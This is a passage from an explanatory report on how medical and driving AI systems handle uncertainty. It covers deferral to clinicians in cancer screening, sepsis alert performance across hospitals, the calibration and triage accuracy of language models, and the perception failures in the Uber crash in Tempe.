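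Leibig, Brehmer and colleagues (2022), in *Combining the strengths of radiologists and AI for breast cancer screening*, proposed a workflow in which a model classifies mammograms and passes uncertain cases to radiologists. This helps only if the uncertain cases contain a large share of the model's errors and radiologists do better than the model on those cases.

### Skin cancer

*Causal Uncertainty-Decomposed Ensemble Learning for Confounding-Aware Skin Cancer Detection in Dermoscopic Images* (Khan and Ahmad, 2026) presents CUDE, an ensemble that sorts magnified photographs of skin into eight diagnoses. Khan and Ahmad trained it on 70% of the 25,331 labelled pictures in the public ISIC 2019 collection, chose the uncertainty thresholds for deferring pictures to doctors on another 10%, and tested it on the rest. The table shows the results when the model kept every test picture and when it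 deferred the 10% or 20% with the highest uncertainty. The last three rows each cover one cancer and give the share of its kept pictures that the model labelled as something else.

| | No deferral | 10% deferred | 20% deferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on pictures kept | 89.7% | 93.2% | 95.1% |
| Melanomas missed | 13.8% | 9.2% | 6.5% |
| Basal cell carcinomas missed | 7.5% | 4.9% | 3.2% |
| Squamous cell carcinomas missed | 14.3% | 10.6% | 7.9% |

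Without deferral, the model gets about 10 of every 100 pictures wrong. If doctors take the 10 least certain pictures, the model gets 6.8% of the other 90 wrong, or about 6, so the 10 deferred pictures contained about 4 of the 10 errors. The next 10 pictures contain only about 2 more. By Chow's rule, deferring those as well is worthwhile only if passing a picture to a doctor is less than about a fifth as bad as making an error. These counts are approximate, because the model's 89.7% accuracy is an average over the eight diagnoses that gives rare ones as much weight as common ones.

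The benefit to patients also depends on how accurate the doctors are. If they too misdiagnosed 4 of the 10 difficult pictures, the clinic would still make about 10 errors per 100. Khan and Ahmad measured accuracy only on the pictures the model kept.

A threshold chosen on past pictures can also fail in a new clinic. If the clinic's camera makes every picture look slightly unusual, all the uncertainty scores may rise, and a threshold meant to defer 10% of cases might defer 40%. If the scores stay low while accuracy falls, the software will still defer about 10% of cases, but it will make more errors on the rest.

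Khan and Ahmad took their pictures for training, setting thresholds and testing from the same collection, which comes mostly from people with lighter skin. When they added artificial hairs, ruler markings and reflections to 500 test pictures, CUDE's accuracy fell to 85.2%, a smaller drop than for an ordinary ensemble of five networks, which fell from 87.3% to 78.9%. The deferral figures come from pictures without these additions, and Khan and Ahmad say a clinic would need to set its own thresholds.

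### When a doctor would do better

High uncertainty is a poor reason to defer a case to doctors if they find it just as hard. Suppose a model is right on 60% of its least certain scans and doctors on 58%. On moderately certain scans, the model is right 80% of the time and doctors 92%. The hospital should then leave the least certain scans to the model and send the moderately certain ones to doctors, which a single threshold on uncertainty can't do.

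CoDoC, a system that Google DeepMind (2023) helped develop, learns from past cases when to rely on an AI model and when to defer to a clinician. It is an add-on, so a hospital can use it without changing the model. On a large set of British mammograms, it produced 25% fewer false alarms than the usual workflow without missing more cancers, and reduced clinicians' workload by 66%. The tests used stored scans, and Google DeepMind described the medical settings as hypothetical.

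CoDoC was less successful with chest X-rays for tuberculosis. It reduced false alarms by 5–15% for three of five commercial AI models, without changing the rate of missed cases. For the other two, no deferral rule based on the model's confidence could have produced a significant improvement. A hospital can't assume that a product's confidence scores are informative enough for deferral just because another product's are.

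Doctors and models can also have different strengths. *CT-based artificial intelligence system complementing deep learning model and radiologist* describes a system for grading liver scarring. Radiologists were better at diagnosing cirrhosis, the most advanced stage, while the model was better at diagnosing early scarring. Letting software choose between them reduced the number of scans that needed a radiologist by 74–92%.

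Other systems save doctors much less work. In *Incorporating uncertainty in learning to defer algorithms for safe computer-aided diagnosis*, a model searched medical records for signs of additional illnesses. Its F1 score, which combines the share of its positive findings that are right with the share of real cases it finds, was 0.70 out of 1. The model had to send about half of all patients to doctors to raise its score to 0.82 on the rest.

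### Mammograms that only AI reads

In the Dutch breast-screening programme, two radiologists read every mammogram. Sarah Verboom's team at Radboud University Medical Center tested whether an AI model could replace both of them when it was certain. According to the Radiological Society of North America's press release *AI Hybrid Strategy Improves Mammogram Interpretation* (2025), the team used 41,469 examinations of 15,522 women in Utrecht between 2003 and 2018. The researchers split the women into two equal groups, chose the thresholds on one group and tested them on the other.

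The model estimated the probability of cancer in the most suspicious region of each mammogram. The uncertainty score was the entropy of that estimate, which is highest when the probability is near 50%. If the score was low, the model alone determined whether to recall the woman for further tests. Otherwise, the decision stayed with two radiologists.

The model's predictions were certain for about 38% of the mammograms. With this hybrid method, the programme would have recalled 23.6 women and found 6.6 cancers per 1,000 examinations, compared with 23.9 recalls and 6.7 cancers when radiologists read every mammogram. The model separated women with cancer from those without it much better when its predictions were certain (an AUC of 0.96) than when they were uncertain (0.87).

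This is good evidence against Cummings's claim that models cannot determine whether their estimates are good enough to use. A simple cut-off identified more than a third of the mammograms as safe to leave to the model, with almost no loss in cancers found. But the test group contained only about 180 cancers, so a small increase in missed cancers could have gone undetected.

One cancer that radiologists had found would have been missed because the model was wrongly certain. It was a ductal carcinoma in situ, a cancer that has not spread beyond the milk ducts, in a 52-year-old woman. The two radiologists had themselves disagreed about her mammogram, and the programme recalled her only after arbitration.

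The model would have made 19% of the recall decisions without a radiologist, although Verboom notes that most women want at least one radiologist to read their mammogram. She also told AJMC (2025), a healthcare publication, that the numbers would differ in the US, where usually only one radiologist reads each examination. The study's conclusion, which AJMC quotes, suggests a more cautious version in which the model would decide alone only when it was certain that the probability of cancer was low, and radiologists would read everything else.

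### Sorting by risk in the MASAI trial

Verboom's team worked out what would have happened to past patients, whereas a randomised trial can show what happens when a clinic changes its methods. Sweden's MASAI trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to standard reading by two radiologists or to screening with AI support. In the AI group, software scored each mammogram's cancer risk from 1 to 10. According to AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*, one radiologist read the mammograms that scored 1–9, and two read those that scored 10. The software also helped the radiologists spot suspicious areas.

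A risk score does not measure the model's uncertainty about that score. Uncertainty can be low both when the model classifies a mammogram as normal and when it classifies one as showing cancer. The table compares how the Dutch and Swedish methods handle four kinds of mammogram.

| | Dutch hybrid method | MASAI |
|---|---|---|
| Low risk, model certain | AI alone | One radiologist |
| Low risk, model uncertain | Two radiologists | One radiologist |
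| High risk, model certain | AI alone | Two radiologists |
| High risk, model uncertain | Two radiologists | Two radiologists |

MASAI therefore tested whether clinics can safely spend less time on mammograms that a model rates as low-risk, not whether a model can identify its own unreliable estimates.

Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) published the final results in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. Their main measure was the rate of interval cancers, which are cancers that screening misses and doctors diagnose before the next round or within two years of the last one. The rate was 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI support and 1.76 without it, a ratio of 0.88 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). The researchers set out to show that AI support would not raise the rate by more than 20%, and the results showed this. The 12% cut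 in AusDoc's headline is less certain, because the results are also compatible with no difference or a small increase.

Screening detected 80.5% of cancers with AI support and 73.8% without it, and correctly cleared 98.5% of healthy women in both groups. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports that radiologists had 44% less reading to do with AI support.

The radiologist who still read the low-risk mammograms may have been important. *Possible strategies for use of artificial intelligence in screen-reading of mammograms* applied a similar ten-point score to 122,969 past examinations in Norway, each read by two radiologists, who had found cancer in 0.61%. If the clinics had treated scores of 1–9 as normal without any human reading, they would have found roughly 100 fewer cancers, lowering the detection rate to 0.53%. Treating only scores of 1–5 as normal would have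 halved the radiologists' reading and lowered the rate to 0.60%.

### Sepsis alerts in different hospitals

AI that works well in one screening programme may not work as well in another. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a review published in September 2026, reports an average AUC of about 0.89 for AI models reading mammograms alone, but the AUC in a new setting could plausibly be anywhere from 0.73 to 0.96. Neither the age nor the design of the studies explains the spread.

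The best-known failure of a model in a new setting involves sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Epic, which makes hospital record-keeping software, sells a model that calculates each patient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes. Staff receive an alert if the score passes a threshold, but if the model underestimates the risk and the score stays below it, no alert prompts them to check the patient.

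Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested the model on 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospital. Its AUC was 0.63, and it was poorly calibrated. It produced alerts for 18% of the stays but missed 67% of the patients with sepsis. Only 7% of the patients with sepsis were both flagged by the model and not treated promptly by doctors.

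Epic had reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83. The University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* attributes the gap to different definitions of sepsis. Epic had identified cases from billing codes and dated the start of sepsis to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The model therefore learned partly to predict what doctors were about to do. Jercich's *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* reports that Epic disputed the study. Karandeep Singh, who co-wrote it, said that Epic's analysis was not wrong but used a definition of little clinical value. Because the definition of sepsis changed along with the hospital, the poor result can't be attributed to the move alone.

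Later research also found that the model's performance varied between hospitals. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports AUCs from 0.47, slightly worse than chance, to 0.83 across several outside tests. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that, among nine hospitals, the model did worse at those where more patients had sepsis, cancer or several illnesses at once, possibly because sepsis is harder to distinguish from other problems in very sick patients.

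Epic released a new version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022 that hospitals can tune on their own past patients. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 227,091 visits to four US health systems, each of which had tuned it. The table shows the threshold each system needed to catch 60% of sepsis cases, and how often alerts at that threshold were right.

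| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patients with sepsis | 5.9% | 7.1% | 3.7% | 2.2% |
| AUC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Threshold, on a scale of 0 to 100 | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Flagged patients who developed sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Sepsis cases excluded for lack of an early blood count | 30.1% | 15.4% | 9.8% | 20.0% |

The new version was better than the old one at all four hospitals, but the threshold had to be more than twice as high at Emory as at Michigan. Michigan would have caught fewer than 60% of its cases with Emory's threshold, and Emory's staff would have received more false alarms with Michigan's. Even after the model was tuned on local patients, the same score still meant different things at different hospitals, so each had to choose its own threshold.

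The last row of the table concerns missing information. Epic advises hospitals to disregard scores from a patient's first hour if there is no blood count yet, because those scores are unstable. This is a sensible form of abstention, but it is based on a rule people wrote rather than on the model's own uncertainty. Under this rule, almost a third of sepsis cases at Michigan had no reliable score before the sepsis began.

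Deferral systems for scans seem to cope better with a change of hospital, although the evidence is thinner. The liver system includes a step that adapts the model to new scans. Its score for ranking the stages of scarring, which works like an AUC, fell only from 0.92 on its original hospital's patients to 0.87 and 0.86 on two outside groups. *Enhancing diagnostic accuracy of medical AI systems via selective deferral to clinicians*, from Google, claims that its system still outperformed both AI alone and doctors alone under several kinds of distribution shift, and with doctors whose readings were not in its training data. Even so, an old threshold might defer too many or too few cases at a new hospital. In the sepsis study, Emory and MetroHealth had the highest AUCs but still needed very different thresholds from Michigan.

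### What happens after deferral

Deferral changes the mix of cases that doctors see. In the Dutch study, younger women with dense breasts were more likely to have uncertain scores, so radiologists would have received fewer mammograms but harder ones. Cancer was no more common among the uncertain mammograms (8.6 per 1,000) than among the certain ones (9.8 per 1,000). The study assumes that radiologists would read this harder selection as well as they had read the same mammograms in the usual mix, which only a trial can test.

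Reading time may also fall by less than the number of cases does. Suppose an easy mammogram takes 30 seconds to read and a hard one takes 60. If a model takes over 38 easy mammograms out of 100 and leaves 62 hard ones, the radiologist's reading time falls by 23%, not 38%. Verboom says that researchers need to measure the effect on reading time, ideally in a trial.

Doctors may also trust the model too much when they see its diagnosis. In *Practical Application of Artificial Intelligence Technology in Glaucoma Diagnosis*, four doctors who saw an AI model's diagnoses disagreed with only 3–5% of them. This is weak evidence of undue trust, because the model was often right and the doctors detected more glaucoma with its help. A better test would measure how often doctors correct the model when it is wrong.

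This matters more under deferral, because the deferred cases are the ones the model is most likely to get wrong. CUDE would have mislabelled about 4 in 10 of the skin pictures it passed on first, so deferring them would help little if the dermatologist accepted its label. Hiding the label avoids this, but also withholds help in cases where the model is right. *Learning to Defer with Guidance on Real World Medical Data* (2026) therefore proposes a system that can let the model decide, pass the case to a doctor with the model's output, or pass it to a doctor without that output.

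In the MASAI trial, radiologists who had the software's help found more cancers without raising more false alarms, which is somewhat reassuring. But that result covers all the mammograms together, so it doesn't show whether radiologists resisted the software's mistakes, or how much of the benefit came from sorting the mammograms rather than pointing out suspicious areas.

In the longer term, doctors could lose skills they no longer practise. Health Education England, which trained staff for the National Health Service, warned that less expert staff might rely on AI instead of developing their own abilities. A deferral system is especially vulnerable to this because it relies on doctors to handle the hardest cases but removes many of the easier ones they could learn from.

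Responsibility for errors is also unsettled. *Medical negligence in the age of statistically superior AI* argues that software for sorting scans does not relieve clinicians of responsibility for false alarms or missed signs of disease. This principle is easier to apply to MASAI, where a radiologist read every mammogram, than to the Dutch method, under which no doctor would have looked at 38% of mammograms.

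## Language models in clinical judgement

IBM's Watson, one of Cummings's examples, beat two of the best *Jeopardy!* players in 2011, partly because it could estimate how likely its answers were to be right. Contestants on this American television quiz lose money for wrong answers but can usually stay silent. For each clue, Watson generated many possible answers, gave each one a confidence, and pressed the buzzer only if the highest was above a threshold. IBM's engineers had fitted these confidences to thousands of old clues with known answers. In one final round, where contestants have to respond, Watson answered "Toronto" to a clue about American cities, adding a row of question marks to show low confidence.

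IBM later sold Watson for Oncology, which recommended cancer treatments. In 2018 the health news site STAT reported that internal IBM documents described "unsafe and incorrect" recommendations. For one lung cancer patient who was already bleeding severely, the program suggested a drug that can cause serious bleeding. Memorial Sloan Kettering, the New York hospital that helped train the program, said it believed this was a test and not advice for a real patient.

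Watson's quiz threshold worked because new clues resembled the old ones and each had a known answer. STAT reported that the cancer program learned from a small number of invented patients, and that its "right" answers were the treatments a few specialists preferred. Engineers could check how often the program agreed with those specialists, but not how often its advice would have helped patients. Watson could also skip a quiz clue with little harm, whereas a cancer patient needs some decision about treatment.

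### Confidence on hard radiology cases

Today's language models have learned from far more medical text than Watson had, and many can also interpret images. Suvrankar Datta's laboratory at Ashoka University in India built Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE) to test them on difficult scans. *Gemini 3.0 Pro Surpasses Radiology Trainees on Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)* (Datta, Buchireddygari and colleagues, 2025) reported that radiologists correctly diagnosed 83% of the 50 cases in the first version, trainees 45% and GPT-5 30%. Gemini 3.0 Pro, released in November 2025, got 51% through its web interface and averaged 57% over three runs through its programming interface.

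RadLE 2.0 followed in July 2026, with 200 cases and 16 models. The Decoder's *AI chatbots reading X-rays can be dangerously confident even when they're wrong* reports that the radiologists scored 988.7 out of a possible 2,000 points on the benchmark's main measure, while the best model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, scored 758. Google's Gemini 3 Pro was the most accurate model and came close to the radiologists when only right answers counted.

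The main measure combines accuracy with confidence. A model can answer "I don't know" for no points, or give a diagnosis with a confidence from 0 to 4. Datta told ReachMD, a medical broadcaster, that the confidence counts as points gained if the diagnosis is right and points lost if it is wrong. For a model with a chance p of being right and a stated confidence k, the expected score is:

pk − (1 − p)k = k(2p − 1)

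A model therefore loses points on average if it reports any confidence in a diagnosis that is more likely wrong than right. But the rule doesn't reward finer distinctions. If a diagnosis has a 60% chance of being right, a confidence of 1 earns 0.2 points on average and a confidence of 4 earns 0.8. A model would maximize its average score by reporting full confidence in every diagnosis with a better than even chance of being right, so this is not a proper scoring rule.

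Datta's description gives a maximum of 800 points for 200 cases, so the published index must weight the confidence levels differently. The problem would remain under any weights that subtract as many points for a wrong answer as they add for a right one, which is how The Decoder describes the scoring.

Models can also reach the same total in different ways. Suppose a fully confident answer gains 10 points if it is right and loses 10 if it is wrong, while "I don't know" scores zero. A model that answered all 200 cases with full confidence and got 138 right would score 760. So would a model that answered only 100 cases with full confidence, got 88 right, and replied "I don't know" to the rest. The first model would give 62 patients a confident wrong diagnosis, and the second would give 12.

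A separate handover index is closer to what a hospital needs to know. It combines how reliable a model's own answers are, how many cases it handles alone, and how well it passes uncertain cases to a specialist. A model that referred every case to a specialist would make no mistakes but would save no work. Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 scored best on this index. Open-weight models (whose parameters anyone can download) and models trained specifically for medicine tried to answer nearly every case and were often wrong with medium or high confidence.

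The Decoder overstates the results when it concludes that the models still lack any sense of their own limits. Fable 5 outscored Gemini 3 Pro despite being less accurate, probably because it was less confident when it was wrong. The results do support the narrower criticism that several models would have scored much better if they had abstained more often. Datta's group plans to add newer models and publish a full paper.

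A model can also answer a question about an X-ray correctly without using the X-ray. *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image* (2026) sorted systems into those that used the image, those that ignored it and those that behaved inconsistently. Three radiologists were more accurate than every system on a balanced test set. If a model ignores the image, its confidence depends only on the text, for example on how often a disease appears with the words in the question. It would be just as confident with the wrong patient's scan.

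### Revising a diagnosis

RadLE presents all its evidence at once, but doctors usually receive findings one at a time and have to revise their opinions. Script concordance tests measure this skill. Each question describes a patient, proposes a diagnosis or treatment, and adds a new finding. The test-taker rates how the finding changes the likelihood of the diagnosis or the case for the treatment, on a scale that usually runs from −2 to +2.

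The usual scoring method compares each rating with the ratings of an expert panel. If six of ten experts choose +1, three choose +2 and one chooses 0, then +1 earns a full point, +2 earns half a point and 0 earns a sixth of a point.

McCoy and colleagues (2025) assembled 750 such questions from ten datasets, according to PcMED Project's *Do LLMs Reason as Well as Attending Physicians?* The models they tested included OpenAI's o3 and DeepSeek R1. Pittman, in *Teaching AI to Think Like a Clinician*, reports that the models did better than medical students but worse than residents (doctors in specialist training) and senior doctors. The study's preprint, *Do Language Models Think Like Doctors?*, reports that the models were particularly weak at processing new information under uncertainty.

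AusDoc's *AI can't beat doctors at this clinical reasoning test* attributes the poor results to overconfidence. According to ICT&health, McCoy says the models often give too much weight to trivial details and fail to change their conclusions when the patient's information changes. He adds that some methods of tuning models to be more helpful made them more overconfident, which is consistent with how post-training can damage calibration.

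These scores measure agreement with a panel of doctors, not accuracy. If the panel misjudges how far a finding should shift a probability, a model that correctly follows Bayes' rule loses points. Residents and senior doctors also have an advantage because they trained in the same profession as the panel. The test is good evidence that models revise estimates differently from experienced doctors, but weaker evidence that they do it worse.

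### Questions without a right answer

In *Large Language Models lack essential metacognition for reliable medical reasoning*, Griot and colleagues (2025) tested whether models notice when a question can't be answered properly. They adapted medical exam questions and added options for "none of the above" and for not knowing. They removed the right answer from some questions, and others were about an organ that does not exist.

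The twelve models, including GPT-4o, generally failed to detect gaps in their knowledge. They gave confident answers even when none of the listed diagnoses or treatments was right. The models Kadavath and colleagues tested had shown a related weakness when "none of the above" was an answer option.

Exam questions almost always include the right answer among the options, so training on them does little to teach a model that every option might be wrong. But a patient with chest pain might have a disease that the doctor has not thought of, or no disease at all.

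### Early and final diagnoses

A differential diagnosis is a list of the conditions that could explain a patient's symptoms. It serves much the same purpose as spreading probability over several answers, because it keeps a doctor from settling on one disease before the evidence justifies it.

Arya Rao's team at Mass General Brigham, a hospital group in Boston, tested the clinical judgement of 21 language models in 2025 and published the results in *JAMA Network Open* in April 2026. Fierce Healthcare's *Gen AI chatbots continually struggle with differential diagnoses* reports that the models received each of 29 standard cases in stages, keeping the earlier parts. Medical students marked the responses at each stage against the MSD Manual, a medical reference book.

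TechTarget's *LLMs struggle with clinical reasoning, study finds* reports that the models gave the right final diagnosis more than 90% of the time when they had comprehensive information, but failed to give an appropriate differential diagnosis more than 80% of the time. The figures aren't directly comparable, because a complete list of possible diagnoses is harder to produce than a single diagnosis. Still, the contrast supports the concern that a high exam score is weak evidence of how well a model handles a patient whose test results have not come back.

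The team combined performance in five parts of clinical reasoning, including differential diagnosis and the choice of tests, into a score called PrIME-LLM. According to HealthDay's *Large language models perform poorly for differential diagnosis* (2026), the score is the area of a polygon with one corner for each part. This penalises uneven performance. A model that scored 0.9 in four parts and 0.2 in the fifth would average 0.76, but its polygon would cover only 56% of the maximum area.

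Models designed to reason at length did better than earlier ones, but epocrates (2026) describes the improvements as incremental. The script concordance, missing-answer and differential diagnosis studies all tested models from 2025 or earlier, so they don't show whether 2026 models have the same weaknesses.

### Emergencies in ChatGPT Health

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a version of its chatbot for health questions, in January 2026. A month later, researchers at the Icahn School of Medicine at Mount Sinai in New York published a test of its triage, which means deciding how urgently someone needs care. Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026) calls the study the first independent safety evaluation of ChatGPT Health.

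TechBriefly's *ChatGPT Health fails to triage 52% of true emergencies* (2026) describes a test in which researchers wrote 60 scenarios and three doctors used guidelines from 56 medical societies to set the right level of urgency for each. The researchers ran every scenario under 16 conditions, which varied details such as the patient's race, gender and insurance, for a total of 960 interactions.

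Digital Health's *ChatGPT Health fails to flag over 50% of medical emergencies* reports that the tool's advice was not urgent enough in 52% of the emergencies it was given. It handled textbook emergencies such as strokes and severe allergic reactions well, but it told patients with diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous complication of diabetes, to see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours.

The chatbot was also too cautious with some cases, sending roughly 65% of non-urgent ones to a doctor, according to Digital Health Insights (2026). Since it erred in both directions, the main problem seems to be that its advice does not separate serious cases from minor ones well enough, and moving the cut-offs for urgency would not fix that.

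In at least one scenario, the chatbot advised waiting even though its explanation described the danger of early respiratory failure. Wang and colleagues found a similar mismatch between models' stated confidence and their decisions.

The 52% figure is less precise than 960 interactions might suggest, because each scenario appears 16 times and a few difficult ones could account for most of the missed emergencies. Fixed scenarios also can't show how a conversation with a worried patient would develop. The failures are still serious, because people who don't recognise their symptoms as dangerous most need good advice about urgency. The test covered the product as it was in early 2026, and OpenAI has since released newer models.

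### Where models beat doctors

In *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models*, Nori and colleagues (2025) at Microsoft found that language models diagnose difficult cases better than doctors, even from incomplete information. They turned 304 published cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* into step-by-step exercises. The doctor or model making the diagnosis starts with a short description of the patient, then asks questions, orders tests at a price, and decides when to stop. A separate language model has the full record and reveals only the information requested.

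Microsoft's system, running on OpenAI's o3, got 80% of the diagnoses right, compared with an average of 20% for the doctors, and spent about 20% less on tests. The exercise is a good test of whether a system can identify missing information and judge when it has enough. However, the doctors were generalists who had to work without colleagues, textbooks or search engines. The journal also chooses unusual cases, and every patient has something to diagnose, so the results don't show how many needless tests the system would order for healthy people.

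Two other studies partly address these limits. Google's language model AMIE listed the right diagnosis more often than unassisted doctors did across more than 300 of the same journal's cases, according to a review in NEJM Journal Watch, which summarises medical research. AMIE was given only the history of each patient's illness, while the doctors also saw test results.

A study in *Science* tested OpenAI's o1 on real emergency patients. TechSpot reports that the researchers compared it with two experienced doctors at several points from triage to hospital admission, using only the information available at each point, and that the model did better overall. Two doctors are a very small sample, but the patients are closer to ordinary medicine than a medical journal's puzzle cases, and their records had not been edited for the test.

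In the same study, o1 included the right diagnosis in its list for 78.3% of 143 journal cases and put it first in 52%, according to epocrates. This result can be compatible with the failure rate of more than 80% that Rao's team found for differential diagnoses, because the two studies scored lists differently. The o1 study checked whether the list contained the diagnosis that turned out to be right, while Rao's team marked the list against a reference book. A list could include the right disease and still omit a dangerous alternative that a doctor should rule out.

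The favourable results are strong evidence against Cummings's claim that such models cannot cope with missing information. They are less informative about how well the models judge their own reliability, because they mostly measure how often the diagnosis was right, not whether the model was less sure when it was wrong.

### Doctors' own confidence

Doctors set a high standard for accuracy on RadLE, but they can also be poor judges of their own reliability. In *Physicians' Diagnostic Accuracy, Confidence, and Resource Requests*, Meyer and colleagues (2013) gave 118 general doctors four written cases, two relatively easy and two hard. They presented each case in stages and asked for a diagnosis and a confidence rating from 0 to 10 at each stage.

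| | Easier cases | Harder cases |
|---|---|---|
| Right diagnoses | 55.3% | 5.8% |
| Average confidence, out of 10 | 7.2 | 6.4 |

Accuracy fell by almost 50 percentage points, while confidence fell by less than one point on the ten-point scale. More confident doctors asked for fewer additional tests. A doctor who was confident but wrong on a hard case would therefore be less likely to order a test that could reveal the mistake.

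Four cases can't establish how well calibrated doctors are in general. Most of the patients they see are less puzzling, and a confidence of 7 might be reasonable for those. The radiologists in RadLE 2.0 beat every model on a measure that penalised overconfidence, which suggests that specialists may judge themselves better in their own field. But Meyer and colleagues' results undermine any argument that overconfidence alone disqualifies a model, because hospitals already rely on overconfident doctors. Hospitals manage this with second opinions, follow-up appointments and further tests, which a patient consulting a chatbot at home does not have.

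### Patients who consult chatbots

Even a model that diagnoses well may not help a patient. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 1,298 people in the UK to use one of three language models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or whatever source they would normally use, such as a search engine. Each participant read medical scenarios, tried to identify the condition and chose what to do, from treating it at home to calling an ambulance.

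| | Identified a relevant condition | Chose the right level of care |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone, average | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using the models | under 34.5% | under 44.2% |

People with a model did no better than the control group on either measure, partly because they often left out important symptoms and sometimes did not act on a correct suggestion. In one example, two people described similar symptoms of bleeding around the brain to a model. One got advice to go to hospital, and the other got advice to lie down in a dark room.

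Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longstanding critic of language models, discusses the trial in *Please don’t trust your chatbot for medical advice*. He gives the 34.5% as the models' own success rate, but it is the rate for the people using them. He argues more convincingly that a doctor would ask about the missing symptoms, whereas the chatbots worked with what they had and lacked the skill to conduct a clinical interview.

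The Microsoft exercise shows that software built around a language model can ask useful questions. Unlike a chatbot at home, it had to gather information, and its questions always got accurate answers. A frightened patient may misunderstand a question or not know the answer. The trial's models are now old, but to fix the problem, a newer model would have to be better at interviewing people as well as at diagnosis.

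Marcus also describes an audit in which five chatbots each answered ten health questions, on subjects such as cancer and vaccines. Nearly half the responses were seriously flawed, yet the chatbots expressed them with consistent certainty, so a patient without medical training would have little way to tell which ones to trust.

AuntMinnie's *Model confidence, reader expertise affect reader-LLM collaboration* describes a South Korean study in which ten readers assessed 100 chest scans with advice from language models. High model confidence was associated with correct decisions, and the researchers suggested that expertise may protect readers from persuasive but wrong explanations.

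A Polish observational study cited by The Decoder offers some evidence for the loss of expertise that Health Education England warned about. It looked at doctors who regularly used AI to find precancerous growths during colonoscopies. When they worked without AI, their detection rate was 22.4%, down from 28.4%. The software was not a language model, and an observational study can't rule out other causes for the decline.

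## Driving systems that must act on uncertain perception

A car keeps moving while its software's estimates are uncertain, so the system cannot wait for a person to review them, as a hospital can with an uncertain scan. Every option, including stopping, carries some risk. Driving therefore tests every step from estimate to action, and investigators have examined several crashes closely enough to show which steps failed.

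### From sensors to steering

Driving software usually works in stages. Perception finds objects in the sensor data and labels them. Tracking links the detections from one moment to the next to estimate each object's speed and direction. Prediction estimates where each object will go, and planning chooses a path for the car. If no path looks safe enough, a fallback takes over, such as slowing down, pulling over or asking a person for help.

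Each stage can pass on its uncertainty or only its best guess. The table shows what later stages lose in the second case.

| | What it produces | Uncertainty it can pass on | What a single best guess leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perception | Objects, positions, labels | A probability for each label, a margin of error for each position | Less likely labels, and objects too faint to report |
| Tracking | Each object's speed and direction | A margin of error for both | Readings that the software rejected as faulty |
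| Prediction | Each object's future path | A probability for each possible path | Less likely paths |
| Planning | The car's own path and speed | The expected loss of each option | How close the second-best option was |

Suppose a car's perception system gives an object on the road a 90% chance of being a plastic bag and a 10% chance of being a rock. If hitting a rock is 50 times as bad as braking for a bag, driving on has an expected loss of 0.1 × 50 = 5, and braking has an expected loss of 0.9 × 1 = 0.9, so the car should brake. But if the planner receives only the label "plastic bag", it has no basis for braking, however good its own calculations are.

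Some developers are moving away from separate stages. According to Teslarati's *Tesla plans big safety improvements for Full Self-Driving v15* (2026), the next version of Tesla's software will use a much bigger neural network that ties prediction more closely to control. Such a network doesn't have to replace an uncertain estimate with a single label halfway through, but it gives investigators fewer intermediate results to inspect after a crash.

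### Why stopping is not abstaining

A car that stops in a traffic lane creates a new obstacle, whereas a chatbot that declines a question leaves the user no worse off. The robotaxi company Cruise told the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) in its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-067* (2024) that unexpected braking may increase the risk of a rear-end collision with a vehicle following closely. Cummings wrote in IEEE Spectrum that self-driving cars seemed to have about twice the rate of rear-end collisions of cars driven by people. She also reported that NHTSA had received 758 complaints by May 2022 about two Tesla models braking for no obvious reason.

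How sure a car should be of an obstacle before braking hard depends on the traffic. Suppose hitting an obstacle has a loss of 100, and braking hard with another car close behind has an average loss of 5. Braking hard is then worthwhile if the chance of an obstacle is above 5%. On an empty road, where braking hard might have an average loss of only 0.5, it is worthwhile above 0.5%. A car that estimates a 2% chance of an obstacle should therefore brake hard on the empty road, but not when another car is close behind. It can still slow down gently in traffic, which gives its sensors time to collect more evidence.

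The options also depend on who is available to help. A driver-assistance system can hand control to the driver, who may need several seconds to understand the situation. A driverless car can request help from a remote assistant if it has a working connection and someone is free to answer. Cummings describes a group of 20 Cruise cars that had lost their connection to the company's operations centre and caused a jam that trapped another driver.

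### Changing labels in Tempe

On 18 March 2018, a Volvo that Uber was testing in self-driving mode killed a woman walking her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* records that the crash happened at 9:58 p.m. on a dry road lit by street lamps.

Bus & Motorcoach News' *Plenty of blame for pedestrian fatality involving experimental autonomous vehicle* quotes the board's finding that the software detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact and tracked her until the crash, but never accurately classified her as a pedestrian or predicted her path. At 40 mph, a car travels about 100 metres in 5.6 seconds.

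Smart Cities Dive reports that the label changed several times, including between "vehicle" and "other". *Blind Spot*, an account from the education company DeepLearning.AI, explains that the software restarted its tracking after each change, so it did not recognise that she was moving into the car's path. A person walking at 1.4 metres per second covers almost 8 metres in 5.6 seconds, about the width of two lanes. Two position readings a second apart would show that movement, but only if the software keeps the first reading when the label changes.

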